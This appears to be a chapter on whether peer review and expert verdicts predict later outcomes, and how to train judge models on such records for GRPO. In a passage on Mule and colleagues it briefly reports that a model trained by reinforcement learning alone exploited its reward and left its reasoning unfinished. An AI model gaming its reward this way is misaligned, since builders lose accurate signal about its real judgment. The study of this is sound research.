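Hiding names does not make the last term constant, because the text still contains signs of prestige. Well-funded groups can afford larger datasets, and they often work on topics they made fashionable. Suppose one draft of the deception study involves training fifty large models, while another uses an equally decisive test on a small open one. A judge trained on journal rank may score the first higher because famous laboratories write plans like that, and the generator would then learn to imitate rich laboratories.

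### Auditing a record and a judge for prestige

No single check covers all these routes, but the following steps catch most of them and need little new data.

1. Hide identities in the training texts. This means removing names, affiliations, acknowledgements and obvious self-citations, along with anything that reveals the verdict. Alharbi points out that the public PDFs of accepted ICLR 2026 papers are the final versions, while those of rejected papers are the versions that reviewers read. Final versions carry the authors' names and a header announcing publication, so a judge trained on the raw files could learn to read the header. Then ask a strong model who wrote each text. GPT-4o-mini recognised the authors of six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers, and the team had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

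2. Match pairs by author and institution. If the same researcher published two papers in the same year and field, one in a leading journal and one in a middling journal, her reputation can't explain the difference. A judge that still picks the right paper has learned something besides prestige. Tong and colleagues put their citation-trained judge through a matched-author test of this kind. Accuracy will probably fall somewhat even for a good judge, because two papers by one person tend to be closer in quality. The fair comparison is with unmatched pairs that are equally close.

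3. Use scores from before the discussion. OpenReview overwrites them, but ICLR displays its reviews while the discussion is still under way, so anyone who saves a copy on the first day has the original scores. Later scores can still be useful, since in TASTE a colleague sometimes caught a misreading.

4. Swap names and measure the change. Give the finished judge the same text under a famous institution and a real but little-known one, and record unrounded scores. Run each version several times, so that random variation doesn't pass for bias. Then make the same kind of swap inside the text, for instance by crediting a method in the deception proposal to a famous laboratory in one copy and an obscure one in the other. All drafts in a GRPO group have the same author, but they can drop different names.

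The size of the change matters only relative to the spread of scores. A swap that moves a score by 0.3 points would hardly affect a conference where papers score from 2 to 9. But in a group of eight drafts whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, it would shift a draft's advantage by about 0.6, rewarding the generator for mentioning the famous laboratory every time.

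## Whether verdicts predict later outcomes

Reviewers who agree with one another and ignore famous names can still choose the wrong work. Another test is how well their verdicts predict what later happens to the papers, plans and performers they judged. This is called *predictive validity*. Published estimates range from no relation to a fairly strong one, partly because most studies can follow only the work that reviewers accepted.

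### NeurIPS papers seven years on

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared each paper's average review score with the logarithm of its citation count, which kept a few famous papers from dominating. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of the same size, so the scores did not detectably predict later influence. They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, mostly in other conferences and journals, and for these the correlation was 0.22. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewing identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

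It also rejected some very good papers. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers had separately marked whether each paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, those marks correlated with citations at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains this, because a clear paper makes reviewers more confident and may also be easier to cite. A judge that learned to predict citations might therefore learn a good deal about clarity, which would improve a generator's prose but not its experiments.

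### How selection hides a correlation

Accepted papers have similar scores, because low-scoring papers were rejected. This alone weakens any correlation between scores and outcomes, an effect known as *range restriction*. Suppose reviewers give each of eight versions of the deception study a score out of ten, somebody runs all eight, and other experts score the finished studies. In this example, each reviewer score differs from the final score by exactly two points.

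| Version | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Score of the finished study | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

Across all eight studies, the correlation is 0.75. If a funder pays only for E to H, nobody learns how A to D would have turned out, and the correlation among the four funded studies is 0.49. The reviewers judged those four as accurately as the others, but the four differ much less from one another, so the same two-point errors lower the correlation more.

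If $r$ is the correlation across all the works, and $u$ is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among the selected works divided by the spread among all of them, the correlation among the selected works is:

$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The correlation falls further as selection gets stricter. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) describe a test for choosing trainee pilots that the psychologist Robert Thorndike studied. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at 0.18 among the top-scoring 13% of applicants.

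By the same formula, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected NeurIPS papers implies about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among the accepted ones, if scores were roughly bell-shaped and the conference simply took the top quarter. The observed correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, which is lower, but by less than two standard errors. Reviewers may be worse at separating good papers from very good ones, as Cortes and Lawrence think, but selection and chance could explain most of the difference between the two observed correlations.

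Strict selection also favors lucky papers. *Does peer review identify the best papers?* simulated peer review on a computer and found that, under every reviewing system it tried, an average reader would rate most accepted papers below the journal's standard. The simulated reviewers had different standards, so a paper could get in by drawing reviewers who happened to like that sort of work.

### What grant scores predict

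The record of grant panels is the most relevant one for the deception proposals because these panels judge plans. The NIH gives each application a percentile, which is the percentage of applications before that panel that scored as well or better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises a 2015 analysis of about 130,000 funded grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer follow-up patents and 19% fewer high-impact publications. The relation held among grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, and among applicants with similar publication records, so the panels seem to have noticed something in the plans that would not be on a CV.

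Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because funding decisions now fall in that range. The score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair of grants, one from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% led to no citations.

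Both results can hold in the same data, though they seem contradictory. Fang and colleagues' trend line drops by 9.6 citations for each percentile point, so a grant at the 5th percentile led on average to 96 more citations than one at the 15th, a large difference when the median grant had about 128. But a few grants with enormous counts pull up the averages, and individual grants vary so much that the score hardly helps in choosing between two of them. Training a generator involves thousands of comparisons, so a judge that is right 54% of the time could still slowly improve the generator if the judge's errors are mostly independent.

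The trend may be partly an artefact. Fang and colleagues point out that citation counts rose over the decades while funding became more competitive, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that most of the predictive power comes from the top 2% of scores. Panels may recognise outstanding plans, or they may favour famous applicants whose papers would attract citations anyway.

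Lindner and Nakamura doubt that funded grants can show whether review scores predict later outcomes. Only 17.4% of the applications they examined, from 2007 and 2008, won funding, and 97% of the winners were at the 30th percentile or better. NIH staff had picked about 15% of the winners ahead of applications with better scores, presumably because they saw special merit in them. Staff also negotiated changes to plans after review, sometimes dropping flawed experiments, so the score can be for a plan that nobody carried out. A proper test would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores and running them as submitted, which would mean paying for many proposals that reviewers thought were bad.

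Range restriction helps explain why reviewers' scores correlate only weakly with outcomes among similar proposals. But a trained judge would face the same restriction, because a generator's drafts for one prompt also span a narrow range. The weak correlation is therefore a better guide to how well a judge would rank those drafts than the stronger correlation across the full range of proposals.

### What happened to rejected manuscripts

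Rejected papers usually get published elsewhere, so verdicts can be compared with later outcomes across a wider range of work at journals than at funders. Nature reported on a study by Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero of 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. Papers with better reviews generally received more citations.

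The study is better known for finding that the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers. This is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because the three journals accepted under 8% of the manuscripts that were eventually published, and random selection at that rate would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Still, editors who could predict future influence well ought to have accepted one or two.

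Verdicts at ecology journals predicted later citations better. According to *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, rejected manuscripts received on average only 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. This comparison holds the journal's name and readership constant. If the rejecting journals had chosen at random, the papers they rejected should have done about as well as others in the new journal, or better if they had moved to a less prestigious one.

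Comparisons between journals are harder to interpret. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed submissions to a journal of social simulation. Rejected manuscripts that other journals published averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the articles the journal accepted. The journal's editors may have chosen well, or specialists in simulation may read and cite that journal more than the others.

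David Card and Stefano DellaVigna studied nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, including rejected papers. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed them closely. But papers by authors with many earlier publications drew more citations than other papers with similar recommendations. Either referees held these authors to a higher standard, which is the reverse of the favouritism seen in the experiments with authors' names, or famous authors attract citations that their papers do not deserve. The interpretation depends on whether one treats citations or referees' judgments as the true measure of quality.

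The BMJ, one of the three medical journals in Siler's study, replied that its editors do not choose papers for their future citations. A journal for doctors might rightly prefer a trial that changes treatment to a methods paper that thousands of researchers will cite. Lindner and Nakamura argue that authors cite whatever helps to persuade their readers, which favours striking positive results over equally relevant weak ones. They add that even studies with more than 1,000 citations often fail to replicate. A low correlation between scores and citations could therefore mean that the reviewing is bad or that citations are a bad measure of quality.

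### How many planted errors reviewers find

Experimenters can test reviewers without using citations if they already know what is wrong with a paper. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues reported an experiment in which they added eight weaknesses to a paper the *BMJ* had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to that average.

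In a larger experiment at the same journal, published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a small effect.

These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list others. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers reported most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with under 40% of the others. So a large share of the favourable verdicts came from reviewers who missed, or at least did not mention, a basic error.

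When reviewers of a deception proposal don't object to its control condition, that is therefore only weak evidence that the control works. Suppose half of all proposals have a broken control and each reviewer notices it 29% of the time, the rate for the first of Schroter's papers. If three independent reviewers assess a proposal and none of them objects to the control, the chance that it is broken falls only from 50% to 26%. Labeling such proposals sound would be wrong about a quarter of the time on that point alone.

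Because reviewers miss errors, their approval is less informative than a specific, correct objection. This fits SoundnessBench, where researchers who later judged the plans alone agreed with the conference's low marks much more often than with its high marks.

### Ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, ran the closest thing to a direct test of verdicts on proposals. They started with expert-scored ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some by human researchers and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

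| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored higher than the other ideas on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the other ideas' scores, by a margin too large to be due to chance. A judge trained on the first set of scores would have learned to prefer the AI ideas, and a generator trained on that judge would have produced more ideas like them.

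Si and colleagues looked for the causes in the written reviews. Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work, and one said that everything depended on the experimental results. Once there were results, reviewers could see that some methods barely beat simple alternatives. They also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked before.

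Some of the AI ideas were not feasible as proposed. One required part of a dataset that does not exist. Another called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers. This had impressed the first reviewers, but the researcher who carried out the idea had a language model do the rating instead. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in this way for six of the 24 AI ideas. Excluding these six did not change the result, so the substitutions explain little of the gap.

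For GRPO, group averages matter less than whether the better-rated idea in a group turns out better, and here the results are even worse. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after was −0.09 for overall scores and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, the correlation for overall scores was 0.16.

Noise accounts for some of that. If each idea had three reviewers before and four after, each with a reliability of 0.3, a perfect match between the underlying opinions would give a correlation of only about 0.6. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.3. The experiment can rule out a close match between first impressions and results for the AI ideas, but not a modest one.

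The later scores are also opinions, though better informed ones. They come from reviewers who make the errors already described, and they depend on how well one person carried out each idea. All the ideas were about prompting, which takes few resources to test, and the AI system is now old. A newer system might cite only real datasets, but reviewers would still have to guess whether its methods work.

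### Predicting experimental results

Si and colleagues suggest avoiding the guesswork by training a judge on the results of past experiments. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen led a team that included Si in trying this. They took pairs of research ideas from published papers and asked experts and models which idea would perform better on given benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier results and given a tool for searching papers was right 64.4% of the time. It reached 77% across all topics and 63.6% on unpublished ideas. Models without this training did no better than chance.

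Experts did better in an earlier comparison in neuroscience. In a 2024 paper, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave experts and models two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was real. The experts were right 63% of the time and the models 81%. But this task is easier than predicting a result from a plan, because both groups could see how the study had been done and check whether the stated result fitted the rest of the text.

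A paper's popularity may be easier to predict than its experimental success. Tong and colleagues' judge picked the more cited of two papers from 2025 in 83.1% of pairs. A paper's topic probably helps a lot in predicting how many people will cite it, and much less in predicting whether its method works.

When a benchmark can measure a plan's success, past results therefore look like better labels than experts' guesses. But they don't cover everything a reviewer judges. For example, a deception study can produce a clear result that is worthless because its control was broken, and no benchmark score will show that flaw.

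### When a verdict causes the outcome

Even a strong correlation between verdicts and outcomes may not show that the judges were right, because verdicts can affect outcomes. A pianist who wins a major competition gets concert bookings and recording offers, some of which would have gone to whoever won. Her later success is therefore partly a result of the jury's choice, and isn't independent evidence that the jury chose well.

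In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours used data on eleven Queen Elisabeth piano competitions in Brussels to separate the effect of a pianist's ranking on their career from the effect of their talent. The organisers draw lots for the order in which the pianists play, so the order can't depend on ability, but it does affect the ranking. Pianists helped by the draw were on average no more talented than the others, so if they also had better careers, the ranking itself must have helped them.

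Suppose that pianists who drew late places finished two ranks higher on average than those who drew early ones, and were 10 percentage points more likely to make recordings later. Dividing 10 by 2 gives an estimated effect of 5 percentage points per rank, which differences in talent don't bias because the places were drawn at random. This works only if the playing order affects careers solely through the ranking. If concert agents came mainly to the later evenings, the calculation would attribute the effect of their interest to the ranking.

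*Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), an earlier version of the study, concludes that high scores affect later success. The juries may also have recognised talent, but the careers alone can't show how much of it they recognised.

The same lottery shows that the verdicts contained error, since the draw would not affect a perfect jury's rankings. *Efficiency and inefficiency in the ranking in competitions* (2001) reports strong evidence of bias in the contest's piano and violin rankings from 1956 to 1999. In *Order effects in the results of song contests*, Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017) found that a randomly assigned running order influenced the experts at the New Wave song contest, and found weaker evidence of the same effect at Eurovision. Recording the running order allows anyone training a judge on jury rankings to correct for this error.

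Asmat, Borowiecki and Law compared jury and audience prizes in 370 classical music contests held between 1979 and 2021. Juries and audiences picked the same winner almost 40% of the time, though agreement ranged from 75% in conducting to 27% in piano. Winning the audience prize predicted winning later competitions, but coming first with the jury did not. Audiences may be the better judges, or jury winners may have less need to enter again, which would make those who do atypical.

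Critics' verdicts on films can be compared with outcomes decades later. In 2015 Max Wasserman, Xiao Han Zeng and Luís Amaral tried to predict which of 15,425 American films were in the National Film Registry, the Library of Congress's list of culturally important films. The number of times later films referred to a film predicted this at least as well as critics' ratings did, especially when the references came from films made at least 25 years afterwards. A director who quotes a scene decades later has less reason to follow the opening-week reviews. But experts advise on which films join the registry, and joining it may bring a film to the attention of new directors, so this outcome isn't entirely independent of verdicts either.

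Journals and conferences create the same loop, because a paper in a famous journal gets more readers and so more chances of citation. The ecology study avoided much of this by comparing papers within one journal. NeurIPS 2014 also allows a comparison within one venue, because it presented every paper that at least one of its two committees accepted. Both committees accepted 22 of these papers, and only one accepted the other 43. The conference's name could not explain a difference in citations between the two groups, though 65 papers are too few to detect a small difference.

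The effect of acceptance on later outcomes matters more for training than for judging reviewers. A high score from a judge model doesn't bring a deception proposal thousands of readers or win its author a grant. To the extent that the past correlation between verdicts and outcomes came from the attention that acceptance brought, it will overstate how much better the drafts the judge scores highly are.

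## Training a judge on past verdicts

A judge usually starts as an ordinary language model, and training adjusts it to predict the labels in a record. There are two main ways to do this.

In *direct fine-tuning*, the model reads a piece of work and answers at once with a label. Training raises the probability $p$ the model gives the recorded label by reducing a penalty of $-\log p$, which is 1.20 when $p$ is 30% and 0.51 when $p$ is 60%. In *reinforced reasoning*, the model writes out an argument before it answers. It tries each example several times, and GRPO makes the attempts that end in the recorded label more likely.

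Training a judge to reason with reinforcement learning requires a way to check its answers. Even in a field without a mechanical checker, a program can easily check whether the judge's prediction matches the recorded verdict, though not whether that verdict was right.

### Research pitches labelled by journal tier

Gong and colleagues applied direct fine-tuning to journal placement in eight social sciences. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited). A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that gave the research question and its theoretical framing but left out the results, authors and journal name. Each pitch's label was the tier of the journal that published the article.

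The training sets were small, with 2,094 to 5,593 pitches per field. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano cost about $10 per field, and fine-tuning the even cheaper Qwen3-4B took about an hour on one GPU. Each tier had the same number of test pitches, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The last column of the table shows how one of the trained models, Qwen3-30B, did on the quarter of pitches where it was most confident.

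| Field | Best trained model | Best untrained model | Trained Qwen3-30B, most confident quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% | 98% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% | 98% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% | 92% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% | 94% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% | 73% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% | 72% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% | 80% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% | 86% |

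Gong and colleagues point out that even a perfect judge of ideas would score below 100%, because journal decisions also depend on how well a study was carried out and written up. They suggest that psychology scored highest because its publishing conventions are the most standardised.

The lists of journals suggest a less flattering explanation, that a model could learn to rate pitches by topic without judging them. Psychology's top tier has four journals, and two of them, *Psychological Bulletin* and the *Annual Review of Psychology*, mostly print reviews of earlier research. The second tier includes *Psychological Methods* and the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, the third includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, and the fourth includes *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality*. A model could learn from these lists to rate a pitch about happiness "fair" and one about religion "limited".

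The economics results fit the pattern expected from such a shortcut. The lower tiers in economics contain many specialised journals, on subjects such as economic history, agriculture and insurance. When the trained Qwen3-30B called an economics pitch "fair", it was right 97% of the time, and for "limited" 91%. In the top two tiers, where the journals cover much the same subjects as each other, it was right 64% of the time for "exceptional" and 48% for "strong".

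Gong and colleagues argue that the models can't be relying on surface cues, because the same models scored close to chance before training. But a model would learn some of those cues only through training, such as that this benchmark puts happiness in the third tier. Models trained only on management did much worse in the other seven fields, averaging 32% to 38%, so most of what they had learned was specific to management.

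### Did the models beat the editors?

In management, Gong and colleagues compared the models with people. Individual editors and editorial board members chose the right tier 36.2% of the time. Their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches where the vote had a clear winner, and a panel of 174 junior researchers did about as well. Eleven leading models without special training averaged 31.1%, while the trained Qwen3-4B reached 59.2%.

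These figures show that the trained model was better at predicting journal tiers, but not whether it was better at recognising good ideas. The survey asked the editors to rate the quality of each idea, but the scoring counted a rating as wrong whenever it differed from the journal's tier, even if the editor had correctly recognised a dull idea from a leading journal.

The model had also trained on 4,479 labelled management pitches, while the editors had seen none. Each pitch had only about three expert votes, too few to average out much noise when the experts barely agree. A fairer comparison would show the editors a hundred labelled pitches before asking them to guess the journal's tier.

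The overlap between the models' and the editors' correct answers is another reason for doubt. A pair of trained models working together was right on 56 of the 89 pitches, and the editors' vote was right on 37. Both were right on 24, close to the 23 or so expected if their successes were unrelated. Two evaluators who recognise good ideas should tend to succeed on the same clear cases, so the models and the editors may have been responding to different things. However, the editors' votes were noisy enough to hide some overlap.

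### Ordering two pitches

Gong and colleagues also showed models pairs of pitches from different tiers and asked which pitch was better. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the management tiers chose correctly for 84.3% of 300 pairs, although its training had included no comparisons. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before that training, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored between 74.0% and 78.7% without it.

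Models that could hardly identify a pitch's tier could therefore often tell which of two pitches came from the higher tier. Many of their errors came from misusing the labels. A model can prefer one pitch to another and still call both strong. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven untrained models never called anything "limited".

We can roughly estimate how often a model should name the right tier from how often it orders pairs correctly, assuming that quality follows a bell curve and the four tiers cut it into quarters. Half of the 300 pairs came from neighbouring tiers. A model that orders 77% of such pairs correctly should name the right tier about 45% of the time, provided it puts the boundaries in the right places. A model that orders 84% correctly should manage about 53%, close to the 55.0% that the trained GPT-4.1 scored.

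By this estimate, over half of the gap between the trained GPT-4.1 and the average untrained model comes from learning where the boundaries are. That doesn't help with GRPO, which only compares drafts with one another. For training a generator, the benefit of Gong and colleagues' method is therefore closer to the 8 points GPT-4.1 gained on pairs than to the 28 points between Qwen3-4B and the untrained average.

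### Using the judge's confidence

A directly trained judge gives each label a probability, and the highest can serve as its confidence. In all 24 combinations of model and field, the trained models were more confident on average when they were right. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, their accuracy averaged 94.6%. The editors' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. GPT-5.5 without training was badly overconfident, with probabilities that differed from its accuracy by about 63 percentage points on average.

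Gong and colleagues propose letting the judge settle the cases where it is confident and having people decide the rest. In management, Qwen3-4B was right on 80% of the quarter of pitches where it was most confident, compared with 59% of all pitches. The figures for the most confident tenth are less reliable, since in management that tenth contains only 12 pitches.

Agreement between models can serve the same purpose. Four models trained on management gave the same label to 51 of the 120 test pitches and were right about 36 of them, or 71%. Gong and colleagues highlight that the four were right all 14 times they agreed on a pitch from a top-tier journal. But a unanimous "exceptional" could still be wrong, because the models also agreed on a wrong label for 15 pitches from lower tiers, and some of those labels may well have been "exceptional".

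A builder could also use the judge's confidence to decide which groups of drafts to skip when training a generator. But if that confidence comes from familiarity with a subject, it doesn't help rank eight drafts on that subject. The builder should therefore check that confidence predicts accuracy on pairs that share a subject.

### Scientific Judge and 720,341 citation pairs

Tong and colleagues took their verdicts from citations instead of journals, compared papers in pairs instead of sorting them into tiers, and trained the judge's reasoning with reinforcement learning instead of using direct fine-tuning. They started with 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of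 them in physics.

The model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Matching the papers by subfield removes the crudest topic shortcut, which is to pick the paper from the more heavily cited field, such as machine learning over number theory.

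On 1,000 test pairs with larger citation gaps, the version built on Qwen3-30B was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the right paper in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always picked the first paper would score zero. This rule explains some very large gains among the smaller models. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, but its first score was worse than random guessing, so most of its early failures must have come from favouring one position.

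GPT-5.4, with no training for this task, scored 81.6%. A thousand pairs are too few to show a real difference between that and 82.7%. As with the management pitches, a strong general model could already order pairs fairly well. Training mainly produced a much smaller model that could do the same, which is still useful because a judge has to score many drafts.

Scientific Judge also did well on labels it had never trained on. It picked the paper with the better review scores in 88.5% of 611 pairs from ICLR, compared with 76.8% for the same model before training. The pairs were about as easy as they could be, because Tong and colleagues used only the top and bottom tenth of papers by average score, after dropping those whose reviewers disagreed most or were least confident. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, and drafts from one generator will seldom differ that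 much.

The judge was nearly as good (86.3%) at picking the paper that had received more news and social media attention. This suggests that it partly learned to judge popularity, though good papers may also attract more attention.

Tong and colleagues then tested whether the judge relied on signs of who had written a paper. They collected 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist, in the same quarter and subfield. In another 245 pairs, the two texts were unusually similar in topic. Training improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points across these two tests, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test.

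Most of the benefit therefore remains when the best-known confounders are held roughly constant. Some of the lost benefit may have come from authors or topics, or the matched pairs may be harder. The control for authors is incomplete, because two papers by the same professor can have different co-authors, one of whom might be famous. On 160 pairs of biology papers, a field missing from that part of the training data, accuracy rose only from 65.0% to 70.6%, or nine pairs.

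### FirstPass and the number of review rounds

Singh and colleagues trained a model on reviews from *Nature Communications* to predict whether a paper went through two rounds of review or more than two. The model reads the paper, the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies, then answers with one word. It was right for 80.5% of 318 test papers, compared with 65.4% for always guessing two rounds.

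Its most useful lesson is to penalise the model only for errors in the answer, a technique called *loss masking*. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the model for failing to predict any token in an example, including the input. Here the typical input was nearly 10,000 tokens long and the answer was a single word, so the answer made up about a ten-thousandth of what the model was learning. Accuracy was 62.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, worse than always giving the same answer, and 80.5% with loss masking. Gong and colleagues also used loss masking.

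Training may have added little beyond that. The trained model was right on 34 papers that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, but wrong on 23 that the untrained model got right. This puts the untrained model's accuracy at 77.0%, and the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

FirstPass also has the advantage of reading the reviewers' opinions. A report that repeats an earlier complaint strongly suggests that another round is coming, whatever the quality of the science. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their model may rely on phrases such as "major revision required", and that extra rounds can result from editorial logistics. A generator's new draft has no reviews, so this kind of judge couldn't score it. It might work better for sorting old reviews by how serious the reviewers' objections were.

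### Whether reasoning helps

Gong and colleagues also tried reinforced reasoning, but their result seems to contradict Tong and colleagues' result. Their reasoning model named the right tier for 40.3% of the management pitches, while the directly trained models scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is tacit, so putting it into words worsens judgment. In a separate test on all eight fields, GPT-5.5 was right 31.2% of the time when it reasoned at length and 32.3% when it answered at once.

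A third experiment makes the comparison easier to interpret. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected pairs of research ideas that other people had already tested on the same benchmark. They used both methods to train 8-billion-parameter models to predict which idea had scored higher.

| | Gong and colleagues | Mule and colleagues | Tong and colleagues |
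|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Journal tier | Better benchmark result | More citations |
| Possible answers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Training examples | 4,479 | 10,619 | 720,341 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 55.0–59.2% | 77.1% | No result given |
| Reinforced reasoning | 40.3% | 71.4% | 82.7% |

The percentages can't be compared across columns because the tests differ. Within a column, direct fine-tuning scored higher both times. Tong and colleagues show that reinforced reasoning can produce a good judge, but they don't report how direct fine-tuning does on the same pairs. It might have done as well or better, so the studies don't really conflict.

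The number of options probably explains some of the difference in how well reasoning worked. In direct fine-tuning, the model always sees the recorded answer, whereas in reinforcement learning it only learns how good its own answer was. A wrong guess then reveals the right answer if there were two options, but leaves three possibilities if there were four. However, Mule and colleagues also used pairs, and direct fine-tuning still performed better, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation.

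The kind of label doesn't seem to be decisive either. On benchmark results, reasoning beat GPT-5, which scored 61.1%, but not the directly trained model. If reasoning failed on journal tiers because taste is hard to put into words, it should have done better on benchmark results, where a model can argue about which method should work.

The amount of data is the most plausible reason reinforcement learning worked so well for Tong and colleagues. They had about 160 times as many examples as Gong and colleagues had in management, and their models were still improving steadily as the data grew. Reinforcement learning also needs a model that can already reason sensibly about the task. When Mule and colleagues used it alone, the model learned to exploit the reward and left its reasoning unfinished. They first had to fine-tune the model on written arguments, including some by GPT-5 that had reached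 the right answer.

The design of the management experiment may have made reasoning look worse than it is. Gong and colleagues gave the reasoning model a reward of 1 for the right tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one. A model guessing blindly would average 0.40 by naming a middle tier and 0.325 by naming the top or bottom one. The reward therefore pushed an unsure model towards the middle, while the test counted only exact matches. Gong and colleagues also scored the reasoning model on the average of eight random attempts, but scored the directly trained models on their single most likely label.

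Systems that write whole reviews often use fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. According to Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning mainly teaches the style and structure of a review, and reinforcement learning then improves its content. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) cites ReviewRL as an example, which added reinforcement learning after fine-tuning and reportedly produced ratings closer to those of human reviewers. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that such systems generalise, which is that they learn from small sets of papers covering a short period.

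### Choices for someone building a judge

Pairs are usually better than tiers for training a judge that will rank drafts. They train the model on the comparison that GRPO needs, and the builder can match them by topic and date so that the judge can't guess the verdict from the subject. The builder can also make such pairs from a record of tiers, by matching a paper in a leading journal with one on the same topic in a lesser journal.

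The main drawback of pairs is the number of comparisons. Ranking eight drafts takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, whereas a tier judge reads each draft once. Averaging the tier judge's probabilities can also give a finer score. If it gives a draft a 10% chance of being exceptional, 50% strong, 30% fair and 10% limited, and the tiers are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the draft scores 2.6. Two drafts that are both most likely "strong" can therefore get different scores.

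Direct fine-tuning is the sensible starting point when there are only a few thousand labels, and the resulting model is far cheaper to run than a reasoning model. Gong and colleagues estimate that scoring 100 pitches costs between $0.001 and $0.10 with a directly trained model and over $10 with a leading reasoning model sampled eight times. At those prices, scoring 100,000 drafts would cost between $1 and $100 with the first and more than $10,000 with the second. A small reasoning model like Scientific Judge would fall in between. Reasoning is easier to justify if the builder has hundreds of thousands of examples or wants explanations that people can read, though these may not reveal what drove the verdict.

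Choosing between citations and editorial decisions is harder. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and are unavailable to a reviewer deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. But a journal's tier also reflects prestige, and it is a coarse label, the same for every paper the journal prints. Citations at least distinguish between papers in the same journal, and there are far more of them.

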